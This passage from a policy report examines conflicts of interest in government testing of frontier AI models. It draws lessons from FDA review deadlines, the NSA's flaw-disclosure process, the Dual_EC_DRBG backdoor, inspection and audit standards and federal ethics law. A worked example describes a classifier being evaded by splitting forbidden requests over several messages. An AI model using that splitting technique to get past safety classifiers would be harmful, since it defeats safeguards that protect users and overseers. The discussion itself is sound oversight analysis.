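The warning matters here because the Gujarat auditors were private, and the firms they audited hired and paid them. CAISI and UK AISI don't depend on fees from developers, so the trial gives no reason to expect 29 per cent of their results to be false. The auditors' conflict of interest also came from their ties to the factories, whereas testers who advise on deployment have a stake in the government's decision. The trial shows that incentives can badly distort technical measurements, but not that advising on a release is a strong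 enough incentive to do so.

Two lessons carry over fairly well. The same people produced more honest reports when their incentives changed, so the remedy doesn't depend on finding testers of unusual integrity. The false reports were discovered only because someone else repeated the measurements soon afterwards. Biased evaluations of AI models could leave a similar trace, with a suspicious number of models scoring just inside a limit. But a second team's results would be fairly comparable only if it tested the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and computing power.

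Duflo and colleagues also mention a study by Griffin and Tang whose setting is closer to a government tester's. At one credit rating agency, one team rated complex financial products and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, judged the products more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades. People in the same organisation, paid for by the same clients, can therefore differ in bias depending on their jobs.

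### Drug reviews and their deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a better match for government testers in one respect, because its staff are public officials who both assess products and decide whether companies can sell them. Companies run the clinical trials, and FDA reviewers examine the evidence.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's drug reviews, and in return the agency has promised to work to a timetable. Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months in 1997 and kept a 6-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics said that the fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies. The targets cover 90 per cent of new drugs, and no law forces the agency to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times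 fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Excess caution may have caused the long waits of the early 1990s, though outsiders could not easily have distinguished it from a shortage of reviewers.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. Using approval times for new drugs going back to 1950, they found that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the original results, the last-minute drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

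Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so these estimates were very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the increase could have been slight or very large. FDA officials replied in the same journal that Carpenter and colleagues had made mistakes in their data and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. The researchers published a correction but stood by their main finding. The original ratios are therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect, and only somewhat better evidence that there was one.

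KFF Health News reports that the last-minute approvals had more problems than drugs that received additional time and scrutiny, which makes time pressure a more plausible explanation for the pattern. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might also pile up near the deadline and cause more problems because they were riskier from the start, but then drugs that went past the deadline should have done at least as badly. Still, the FDA didn't assign deadlines at random, and the drugs may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

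Even if the finding is right, it concerns a deadline combined with a dual role. The FDA could have met its target by rejecting a drug, so a deadline alone does not force reviewers to be lenient. Reviewers who had run out of time may have approved doubtful drugs because a rejection would have been harder to defend, or they may have missed problems. Separate assessors with the same deadline would have missed problems too. The study is therefore a better argument for giving AI testers enough time than for removing their say in the decision. Thirty days is very short by the FDA's standards, and a developer can give testers even less.

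### Who watches a drug after its approval

In September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved it five years earlier. Critics asked why the agency hadn't acted sooner, and the government commissioned a review from the Institute of Medicine, an independent health advisory body. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, came out in 2006.

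The review examined two offices within the FDA's drug centre. One approved new drugs and also decided what to do about problems that appeared later. The other monitored the safety of drugs already on the market, but it had fewer resources and mostly acted as a consultant to the first. If the monitoring staff saw a danger, they had to convince the people who had approved the drug. The review described this as a serious imbalance.

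They recommended putting a member of the monitoring office on the team that reviews each new drug, and giving the two offices joint authority over safety measures after approval, rather than moving drug safety to a separate agency. There are sensible reasons for keeping the offices together. The people who approved a drug know the evidence best, and a safety office that never had to consider a drug's benefits might want to withdraw too many drugs.

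The review relied on expert judgement rather than an experiment. It didn't measure how many warnings the approving office had wrongly resisted, and Vioxx might have stayed on sale just as long under a different arrangement. But this case is closer to AI testing than the case of the Gujarat auditors, because everyone involved was a public official and the conflict came from having to reconsider the agency's own earlier decision.

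CAISI has never had the FDA's legal power to approve a product, so its staff should find it easier to admit that a model they tested has turned out to be dangerous. But if they had also advised the government to allow its release, they would be in a similar position to the FDA officials who approved Vioxx. They would also have to reconsider their advice more often than those officials, because a developer can replace a model's safeguards overnight, while a pill's ingredients stay the same after approval.

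## Other missions and political control of the testers

The FDA's two offices had different roles, but both existed to make sure medicines were safe and useful. The agencies that test AI models, however, have other work that can conflict with safety. The NSA needs software flaws for spying, the Commerce Department promotes American companies, and the Pentagon buys AI models. In 2026, White House officials also reportedly took closer control of CAISI, and at least one of them was dealing with developers over their releases at the same time.

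### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. These jobs rarely conflicted during the Cold War, because the Soviet army used its own equipment. Today a Chinese general and a nurse in Ohio may well have the same make of phone. If the NSA finds a flaw in it, it can tell the manufacturer, which would protect the nurse, or keep the flaw secret and use it to read the general's messages.

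The NSA chose to keep a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. It built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit the flaw and reportedly used it for more than five years, until it lost control of the tool. By most accounts the agency then warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The hospitals could have installed the patch in the two months before the attack, but they would have had about five years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw at the start.

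The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to other agencies and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If the agencies can't agree, a board drawn from the main security, economic and intelligence departments votes. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether someone else is likely to find the flaw, and what the government could learn by exploiting it. Each year, they must reconsider every flaw they've kept secret.

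The NSA runs the secretariat for this process, although it probably has more to lose from disclosure than any other agency. It can be outvoted, since Commerce and Homeland Security also have seats on the board, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens. The intelligence agencies reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but did not report how many it kept secret.

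Frontier models will probably make these choices much more common. Suppose the NSA tests a model by having it search widely used software, and it finds 200 unknown flaws. The agency's defenders would want to report them all so they could be fixed, while its spies would want to keep the most useful ones secret. The NSA might also find a jailbreak and keep quiet about it, perhaps because foreign officials use the model. The 2017 rules cover flaws in computer products, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one.

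There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld a flaw it found in an AI model, but a developer would have trouble finding out if it had. In a June letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, interprets Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, though the order's wording is less clear. If Budd is right, a developer that hears nothing won't know whether the NSA found no flaws or found one and kept it secret.

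One answer is to split the agency. In 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked thousands of NSA documents, President Obama asked a group of five to review the government's surveillance. They advised him to turn the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Department of Defense. They worried that the NSA's spies would be reluctant to see a patch that shut them out of a system they were spying on. They also said that senior managers notice the intelligence from a successful break-in, but steady defensive work produces few such visible successes. Outside experts had told the group that they no longer trusted the NSA's commitment to defence.

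Obama did not split up the NSA. In 2016 its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead merged the defensive directorate with the spying one, so that the people who attacked networks and the people who defended them would work more closely together. In 2019 the NSA set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave the defenders their own leader again, but that leader still answers to the same director as the spies.

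The Trump administration's cuts to CISA will make it hard for the agency to argue with the NSA about the classified benchmark. CISA shares responsibility for the benchmark and ought to be a useful counterweight to the NSA because it has no spying mission. But according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House also proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million.

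### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

NIST, CAISI's parent institute, once let the NSA's intelligence mission damage its work. The case concerned the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict these numbers can work out the keys and read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption itself.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the other three, and cryptographers wondered why anyone would want it.

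The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator multiplies Q by a secret number, *s*, and releases most of the result as its random output. It then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. One output gives him nearly all of *s* × Q, and he tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. When he multiplies the right one by *d*, he gets *d* × *s* × Q, which is the same as *s* × P. That gives him the generator's next secret number, and he can predict everything it produces from then on. Everyone else would first have to find *d*, a calculation that elliptic curves make impractical.

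Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out publicly in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew *d*, and nobody has proved it since. But the standard gave values for P and Q without explaining where they came from. A NIST cryptographer had asked about Q in 2004. According to emails that NIST later released, a contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q more openly.

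NIST kept the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, in its standard for another six years. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos among Snowden's documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and the following year it dropped it from its draft guidance. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products.

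NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, and there is no evidence that its staff knew of a back door. They seem to have deferred to the NSA, which had far more cryptographers. NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to examine what had happened, and in July 2014 it published their views with its own recommendations. The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee suggested asking for changes to that requirement wherever it hindered independent work.

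NIST did change how it develops cryptographic standards. In 2016 it published principles for its cryptographic work, including openness and public comment. Later that year it invited cryptographers around the world to propose methods that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. It accepted 69 proposals and published them so that anyone could try to break them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and NIST never adopted it.

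CAISI could end up in a similar position to NIST's cryptographers in 2006. It is a small office with good technical staff, and the NSA is a very large agency with secret knowledge of how attackers work. Budd wants the two to work together, which makes sense as long as CAISI has enough people to tell the NSA when it is wrong. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders cannot check it for mistakes or convenient gaps. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method.

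### Why use attackers as testers at all?

The NSA's defenders reply that people who break into systems for a living make the best testers. They know which attacks work against real targets, while an academic may know only which ones work in a laboratory. They also know what foreign spies can already do, so they can judge whether a new model would help those spies much. A tester without this knowledge might raise the alarm over a capability that any competent intelligence service has had for ten years.

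The history of encryption partly supports them. In the 1970s, when IBM was designing DES, the cipher that banks came to rely on, the NSA persuaded the company to use a shorter key, which made it easier for anyone with enough computing power to try every key. But the agency also checked the core of the design, which turned out to resist a powerful attack that academics discovered only around 1990. IBM and the NSA had known about the attack all along and kept it secret. In January 2020, the NSA reported a serious flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft and took public credit for finding it.

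The 2013 group accepted that experts learn from both attacking and defending, and said the two sides should keep working together after a split. That seems right. The NSA's skill is a good reason to let it attack a model, but it gives the agency no special claim to decide what to tell the developer afterwards. That decision requires weighing intelligence against everyone else's security, and being good at hacking doesn't make someone better at that.

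### The government as promoter and customer

CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, exists largely to help American business. Transformer quotes the department's mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity", and points out that this could sometimes put the department at odds with CAISI's work on safety. The two goals are often compatible, since customers are more likely to buy models they trust. They conflict when a test shows that a profitable model's release should be delayed.

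The administration has made CAISI part of the effort to promote the industry. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that CAISI's 2025 name change came with a shift in focus from safety towards innovation. Lutnick announced at the time that CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. He also gave it the job of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

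Companies and the government both benefit from having a single point of contact, but the staff who must keep the relationship friendly then have to report the flaws. CAISI also risks reviewing its own work when it tests developers who have followed its guidance. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the institute updated in September 2026, describes testing, guidelines and standards as parts of the same effort.

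CAISI's public reports on Chinese models show how promotion and testing can overlap. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported that they were weaker and much less secure than American ones. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Budd praises this work because it helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The findings may well be right, and other researchers can repeat the tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But an unfavorable report on DeepSeek served both the department's interest in sales and its interest in security. Those interests would conflict if CAISI had to report serious problems in an unreleased OpenAI model, and very few people could repeat that test.

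Former staff say that business interests have already won in another part of the department, the one that enforces export controls on advanced chips. Four of them spoke anonymously for CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, and one described "an inexplicable refusal" to use the department's powers for national security. In May 2025 the department also withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in a disputed smuggling case, and that the department restricted the company concerned on 23 November. The accusations don't concern CAISI's tests, but they suggest that CAISI's superiors may give commercial arguments a lot of weight.

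The government is also a customer of the companies it tests. A buyer has good reason to want honest tests, because it will suffer if the product fails. But it also wants the product on its own terms, and the Pentagon had a serious dispute with Anthropic when the company insisted on limits to military use. The NSA, whose director determines which of Anthropic's models are "covered", is part of the Pentagon.

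This quarrel made the export controls on Fable 5 look suspicious to some people. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS News that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon report considered the government's response an overreaction. He also stressed that the government and Anthropic had already been fighting. That doesn't prove officials were punishing the company, and they may have just panicked. But a government with a grudge against a supplier will struggle to convince people that a harsh decision rests only on the tests.

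### A director for four days

The dispute with Anthropic also seems to have contributed to CAISI losing a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him after four days, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

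The department gave a milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It said it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but in both the government changed its plan within days.

A former Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models, especially if he still owned shares. The government could have addressed this by making him sell any shares and keeping him out of decisions about the company. But the administration reportedly objected to him because it was angry with Anthropic. CAISI's remaining staff could easily have concluded that sympathy for Anthropic would hurt their careers, and two months later they had to test Fable 5's safeguards.

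Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. NDTV reported that the administration had not disclosed his reasons. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became CAISI's acting director while keeping his NIST job, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported that the White House had also left CAISI off the list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

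### The halt to published assessments

The instruction to pause CAISI's public reports became known on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a White House fight over who should review powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

Three days after the halt, the government restricted Fable 5, and CAISI apparently could not publish its own results. When CAISI tested the safeguards again at the end of the month, the public learned its opinion from Anthropic. The halt therefore hurt CAISI's credibility even if nobody tried to influence its conclusions. It also removed a protection for the staff, because a superior who wants a softer report has to be more careful if the testers can publish the original.

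Officials had a reasonable argument for a short pause, because a careless public report might have revealed part of the classified benchmark they were about to create. That argument weakened once they finished the framework in August.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 26 June, Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to ask that CAISI be free to publish as much as possible. Lutnick, who was formally in charge of CAISI, only received a copy. A 3 August letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) about access to AI models went to six officials, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios, but to nobody who worked at NIST or CAISI. The senators evidently thought that the important decisions came from higher up.

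Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain about CAISI's unstable leadership and about missing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI had left this information out of its latest evaluations of such models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). His complaint about publication is narrower than the Associated Press's account, which describes a general halt. The evaluations he meant may date from before June, or CAISI may have kept publishing some work on Chinese models after it stopped reporting on American ones. The second possibility would be more worrying, because the public would then hear only about the flaws of foreign competitors.

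### Who runs CAISI?

Formally, CAISI answers to NIST's director and then to Lutnick. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

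The story relies on unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment. But the story fits Budd's choice of addressees. If it is right, the arrangement began around April, before the halt to publication and the export controls on Fable 5.

Two former officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals, told the Associated Press about the more recent request for informal reporting. The AP did not name the White House office involved, so this may be the same arrangement or another one. Informal reporting is in some ways worse than a formal transfer. If a formal superior changes a report, investigators can ask to see the instructions. A tester who gets a phone call from the White House may have nothing in writing, and may not be sure whether it was an order or a suggestion.

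The two offices reportedly running the tester also took part in decisions that its results could affect. The NSA's director must consult the heads of both offices about covered models. Cairncross helped lead the government's response to Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, and he took part in the talks with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Semafor did not identify the White House offices that asked OpenAI for a limited release.

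This is a more direct conflict than the one inside the Commerce Department. Cairncross could have been helping to manage the team that tested GPT-5.6 while he was discussing its release with the developer. A bad result might have strengthened his position in those talks, or embarrassed him if he had already agreed to a launch. There is no evidence that he asked for a particular result, but everyone at CAISI must have known he would read it.

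### The case for staying close

Some people want to move CAISI closer to the President because that could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. They have a point, because CAISI's results seem to have had little influence in June, when it was further away. Moving its leaders closer to the people who decide might at least get the results read.

Britain is the best evidence for this view. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, which both spies and defends, like its American counterpart, the NSA. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Despite being so close to political power and having these links to GCHQ, UK AISI has found more publicly reported flaws in American models than CAISI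 has.

The comparison makes the White House plan look better than it is, though. British ministers don't decide whether OpenAI can launch a model, so Leung's position gives her influence without much of a stake in any particular release. UK AISI also has a larger staff and can publish. CAISI would move closer to officials who negotiate with developers, at a time when it was not publishing its assessments.

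Testers who are close to the White House are also close to one side in its internal disputes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Bessent, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing David Sacks' more industry-friendly work. A tester who reports to one of these people may lose the trust of the others, who could then dismiss an inconvenient finding as another move by a rival.

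Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote in a letter that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI got $10 million. ABC News also uses the $10 million figure. Transformer's figure of about $15 million adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Given this difference, the comparisons with Britain roughly agree. If $10 million is an eighth of UK AISI's budget, that budget is about $80 million, and if UK AISI's budget is almost six times $15 million, it is a little under $90 million.

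Larger sums have so far been proposed only in Congress. A bill that the House Science Committee considered in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that the rules allowed, and a discussion draft of another bill proposed $100 million. Seven months after the reported co-management began, CAISI had taken on the risks of closeness, but there was no sign that the arrangement had brought it a larger budget. Judging the arrangement by this is slightly unfair, since Congress normally sets budgets once a year.

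### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration. From January the chairs will be able to compel the release of documents, which letters like Khanna's cannot do. They could ask for a copy of the June instruction to stop publishing and any written agreement on who manages CAISI. Drafts of CAISI's test reports would be the most useful, because they would show whether anyone outside the team had changed the findings.

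Cairncross lost his job in November. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, writes that Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting National Cyber Director. It is unclear whether she also took over his reported role at CAISI. If she did, an official from the Pentagon, which fell out with Anthropic, now helps manage the office that tests the company's models.

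His departure also weakens the case for keeping testers close to officials. An office that gains its influence through one official can lose that influence when he leaves, and his successor may have other plans. CAISI has little legal protection against this because no law sets out its duties. By contrast, Congress has written the independence of the Pentagon's chief weapons tester into law.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. CNA reported that the companies set the end of the year as the deadline for hiring their external auditors and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. Its report does not mention CAISI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would play if companies hired their own evaluators.

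At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". CNA's report does not name the agency that made it. The NSA and NIST have the most relevant experience, but after Dual_EC_DRBG many cryptographers will want to see the reasoning behind an assessment from either agency before accepting it.

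## Rules for handling conflicts of interest in testing

Laboratories, inspectors and auditors faced conflicts of interest long before anyone tested an AI model. They have written detailed rules for handling these conflicts, but the rules differ more than one might expect.

Suppose a government team finds that a model's classifier misses forbidden requests when the user splits them over several messages. The team advises the developer to retrain the classifier on whole conversations. The developer does so, the same team attacks the new classifier and fails to get past it, and the team leader writes to the minister recommending release. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, but some rules would still forbid what the team did, others would allow it with precautions, and several wouldn't apply.

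### Laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and accreditors

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish standards for organisations that check other people's work. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. Their rules get stricter as the checking gets closer to approval.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and be able to show how it removes or reduces them. It must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. But it may advise the people whose products it tests, so the team in the example could probably comply by having a colleague check the retest.

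Two of the standard's lesser-known rules would help with AI models. A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must first define its decision rule, including how it allows for measurement uncertainty. This makes it harder to choose the pass mark after seeing the result. The laboratory must also label opinions as opinions and record the basis for them. A laboratory that called a model's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", as CAISI reportedly did with Fable 5, would have to record its reasons.

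ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine things such as lifts and boilers and often have to rely on professional judgement. The 2012 edition divided them into three types. Type A bodies were independent of everyone involved. Type B bodies, such as a factory's own inspection department, inspected only for the organisation they belonged to. Type C bodies also belonged to an organisation that made, supplied or used the items, but could inspect for outsiders.

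The April 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 replaced types B and C with a single category, "type non-A". According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditor, a type A body must have no part in the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance of what it inspects, or of competing items. It must also avoid anything else that could conflict with its independence of judgement. Designing a repair and then inspecting it would almost certainly break these rules. A type non-A body may do both, but must normally use different people for each.

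Government inspectors can be type A. In 2014, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, saw no obstacle to this for an inspection body that could also impose fines. So under the old edition, having some power over the companies it inspected didn't disqualify a body. That answer may need to be revisited, because NATA explains that the "parties involved", which a type A body must be independent of, now include purchasers and regulators.

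Whether CAISI could be type A depends on what counts as its organisation. The Commerce Department regulates exports of AI models, and other parts of the federal government buy them. If the whole government counted as one organisation, CAISI couldn't be type A for any model that a federal agency uses. If only CAISI or NIST counted, it might qualify, but answering to the Commerce Secretary would still be a problem whenever he was making a decision about a model.

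ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers, which declare that a product meets a standard, and is the strictest of these standards on advice. According to Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), a certifier and the rest of its legal entity must not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the certified product, or offer consultancy. The person who decides on certification must not have taken part in the evaluation.

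A certifier can be a government body. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* quotes a related standard for certifying management systems, in which the ban on consultancy "also applies to that part of government identified as the certification body". *Management of impartiality*, guidance for certifying measuring instruments, contains nearly the same sentence about products. The wording suggests that other parts of the government could still give advice. If CAISI certified models, the Energy Department's nuclear experts could therefore keep helping Anthropic with its safeguards, but CAISI's own staff would have to stop.

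ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditors, the bodies that check testing and certification organisations. An accreditor must not offer the services it accredits others to provide, or sell advice to the organisations it accredits. These rules could soon be relevant to CAISI, because a June 2026 discussion draft of a US federal bill would have it license private organisations to assess frontier models. If CAISI also kept testing models itself, it would be licensing organisations that do the same work as its own staff and might contradict their results.

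### Where reporting ends and consultancy begins

Testers have to be able to explain what is wrong, so the rules have to leave room for helpful comments. European Accreditation's *Question 49.4 ISO/IEC 27006-1 5.2.2 Conflict of interest* quotes the rule for information security auditors. They may point out opportunities for improvement that they notice during an audit, "without recommending specific solutions". This doesn't count as consultancy, but giving a client specific advice, instructions or solutions does.

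In the example, the team could report that the classifier missed 40 of 100 split requests and seemed to read each message separately. It could also say that the developer should look at how the classifier handles whole conversations. It would cross the line around the point of telling the developer to retrain the classifier on whole conversations, and helping to write the code would be well over it.

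According to European Accreditation, the product standard defines consultancy a little differently, as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing a product. One sentence of advice in an email might not count as taking part in the product's design, although it would be consultancy under the rules for management systems. Weekly meetings with the developer's engineers, such as those UK AISI held with OpenAI in 2025, would be harder to defend under either definition.

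Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest a sensible rule for AI. Under this rule, the evaluator describes the problem and the evidence that would show it had been solved, but leaves the solution to the developer. After the developer makes its changes, the evaluator retests the system and checks whether they have broken anything else.

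A rule that lets testers report faults but not recommend fixes works less neatly for models than for most products, because a good bug report can provide much of the fix. If a red team hands over 500 conversations in which it got past a classifier, the developer can use them as training data. The red team hasn't recommended anything, but in a retest the new classifier will be especially good at catching that team's attacks. The team can reduce this problem by withholding some of its successful attacks from the developer and using them in the retest.

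### Government auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, takes a more flexible approach. Its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, sets rules for auditors of public bodies and lists seven threats to their independence. The right-hand column applies them to AI testing.

| Threat | What it means | How it could arise in AI testing |
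|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor | A tester owns shares in the developer |
| Self-review | The auditor judges the results of her own earlier work | She retests a repair that she proposed |
| Bias | Political or other convictions make her less objective | She is certain that every frontier model is dangerous |
| Familiarity | She is too close to the people she audits | She has met the same engineers every week for a year |
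| Undue influence | Someone outside the audit body puts pressure on her | A White House official phones about a draft |
| Management participation | She does management's job | She decides which safeguards the developer will use |
| Structural | The audit body's place in government makes it harder to report objectively | Her own department has to decide on the release |

Auditors must look for these threats, judge how serious they are, separately and together, and apply safeguards. They might take someone off the team, ask a colleague from outside it to review the work, or have another audit organisation repeat part of it. If no safeguard is enough, they should turn the work down or stop. Government auditors sometimes can't do either because a law requires the audit, so they must disclose the problem in their report. The same disclosure rule would be good for CAISI, which can hardly refuse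 when the Commerce Secretary wants a model tested.

The Yellow Book is less strict than the certification standard about proposing repairs. Government auditors routinely recommend improvements and later check whether anyone made them, as the Pentagon's inspector general did with red-team findings. They stay independent because the audited organisation's managers decide which recommendations to accept and take responsibility for the results. Auditors lose their independence if they make those decisions themselves or design controls that they'll later audit. So the team in the example could suggest a new classifier and later test it, provided the developer had the skill to judge the suggestion and the freedom to reject it. A developer may not feel free to reject it if the government has just taken its model off the market.

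The structural threat is the most interesting one for CAISI because most other conflict rules focus on individuals and companies. When an audit body sits close to the people it audits, the GAO looks for legal protections, such as laws that stop those people from interfering with the scope, timing or reporting of an audit, and laws that require the legislature to be told the reasons for removing the body's head. CAISI had neither in 2026, when officials reportedly halted its public reports and replaced its director after four days.

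The Yellow Book, GAO's government auditing standards, doesn't bind CAISI because CAISI's evaluations aren't government audits. The Yellow Book's 2024 revision mainly changed how audit organisations manage the quality of their work. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* says that GAO staff have to declare their independence every two weeks. This may be excessive, but it makes them less likely to overlook a new conflict of interest, such as a spouse's new job.

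### Officials with money at stake

One conflict rule certainly covers CAISI's staff, because it is a criminal law that applies across the executive branch. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, officials must not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban covers recommendations and advice as well as decisions, so it still applies to a tester when someone else decides on the release. Breaking it can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

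The law also counts the interests of an official's spouse and young children, and of any organisation negotiating with the official about a job. A CAISI tester whose husband owns OpenAI shares must not work on OpenAI's models, and perhaps not on a rival's model either if delaying it would predictably help OpenAI. A tester in talks about a job at Anthropic must stop testing Claude. The rule on job negotiations is especially useful in AI because the companies and the government hire from the same small group of experts.

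An official's superior can waive the ban in writing if the interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. Regulations also exempt some small holdings, including up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares when a matter involves particular companies. Shares in a private company don't qualify for that exemption. Separate ethics rules discourage officials from working on matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency approves it.

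These rules could have dealt with much of the concern about putting Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of CAISI.

But section 208 covers only financial interests. In the example, nobody on the team has one, so the law permits every step. It would also permit an official to test a model whose release her minister had already promised, or to judge a repair she had designed herself. Nor does it cover the Commerce Department's interest in promoting American business, because that isn't the tester's personal interest.

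### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. It shows how conflict-of-interest rules work when there are deadlines and large customers. In the traditional process, a company that wants to sell such a service chooses and pays an approved private assessor. An accreditor checks the assessors against ISO/IEC 17020 and some additional FedRAMP requirements.

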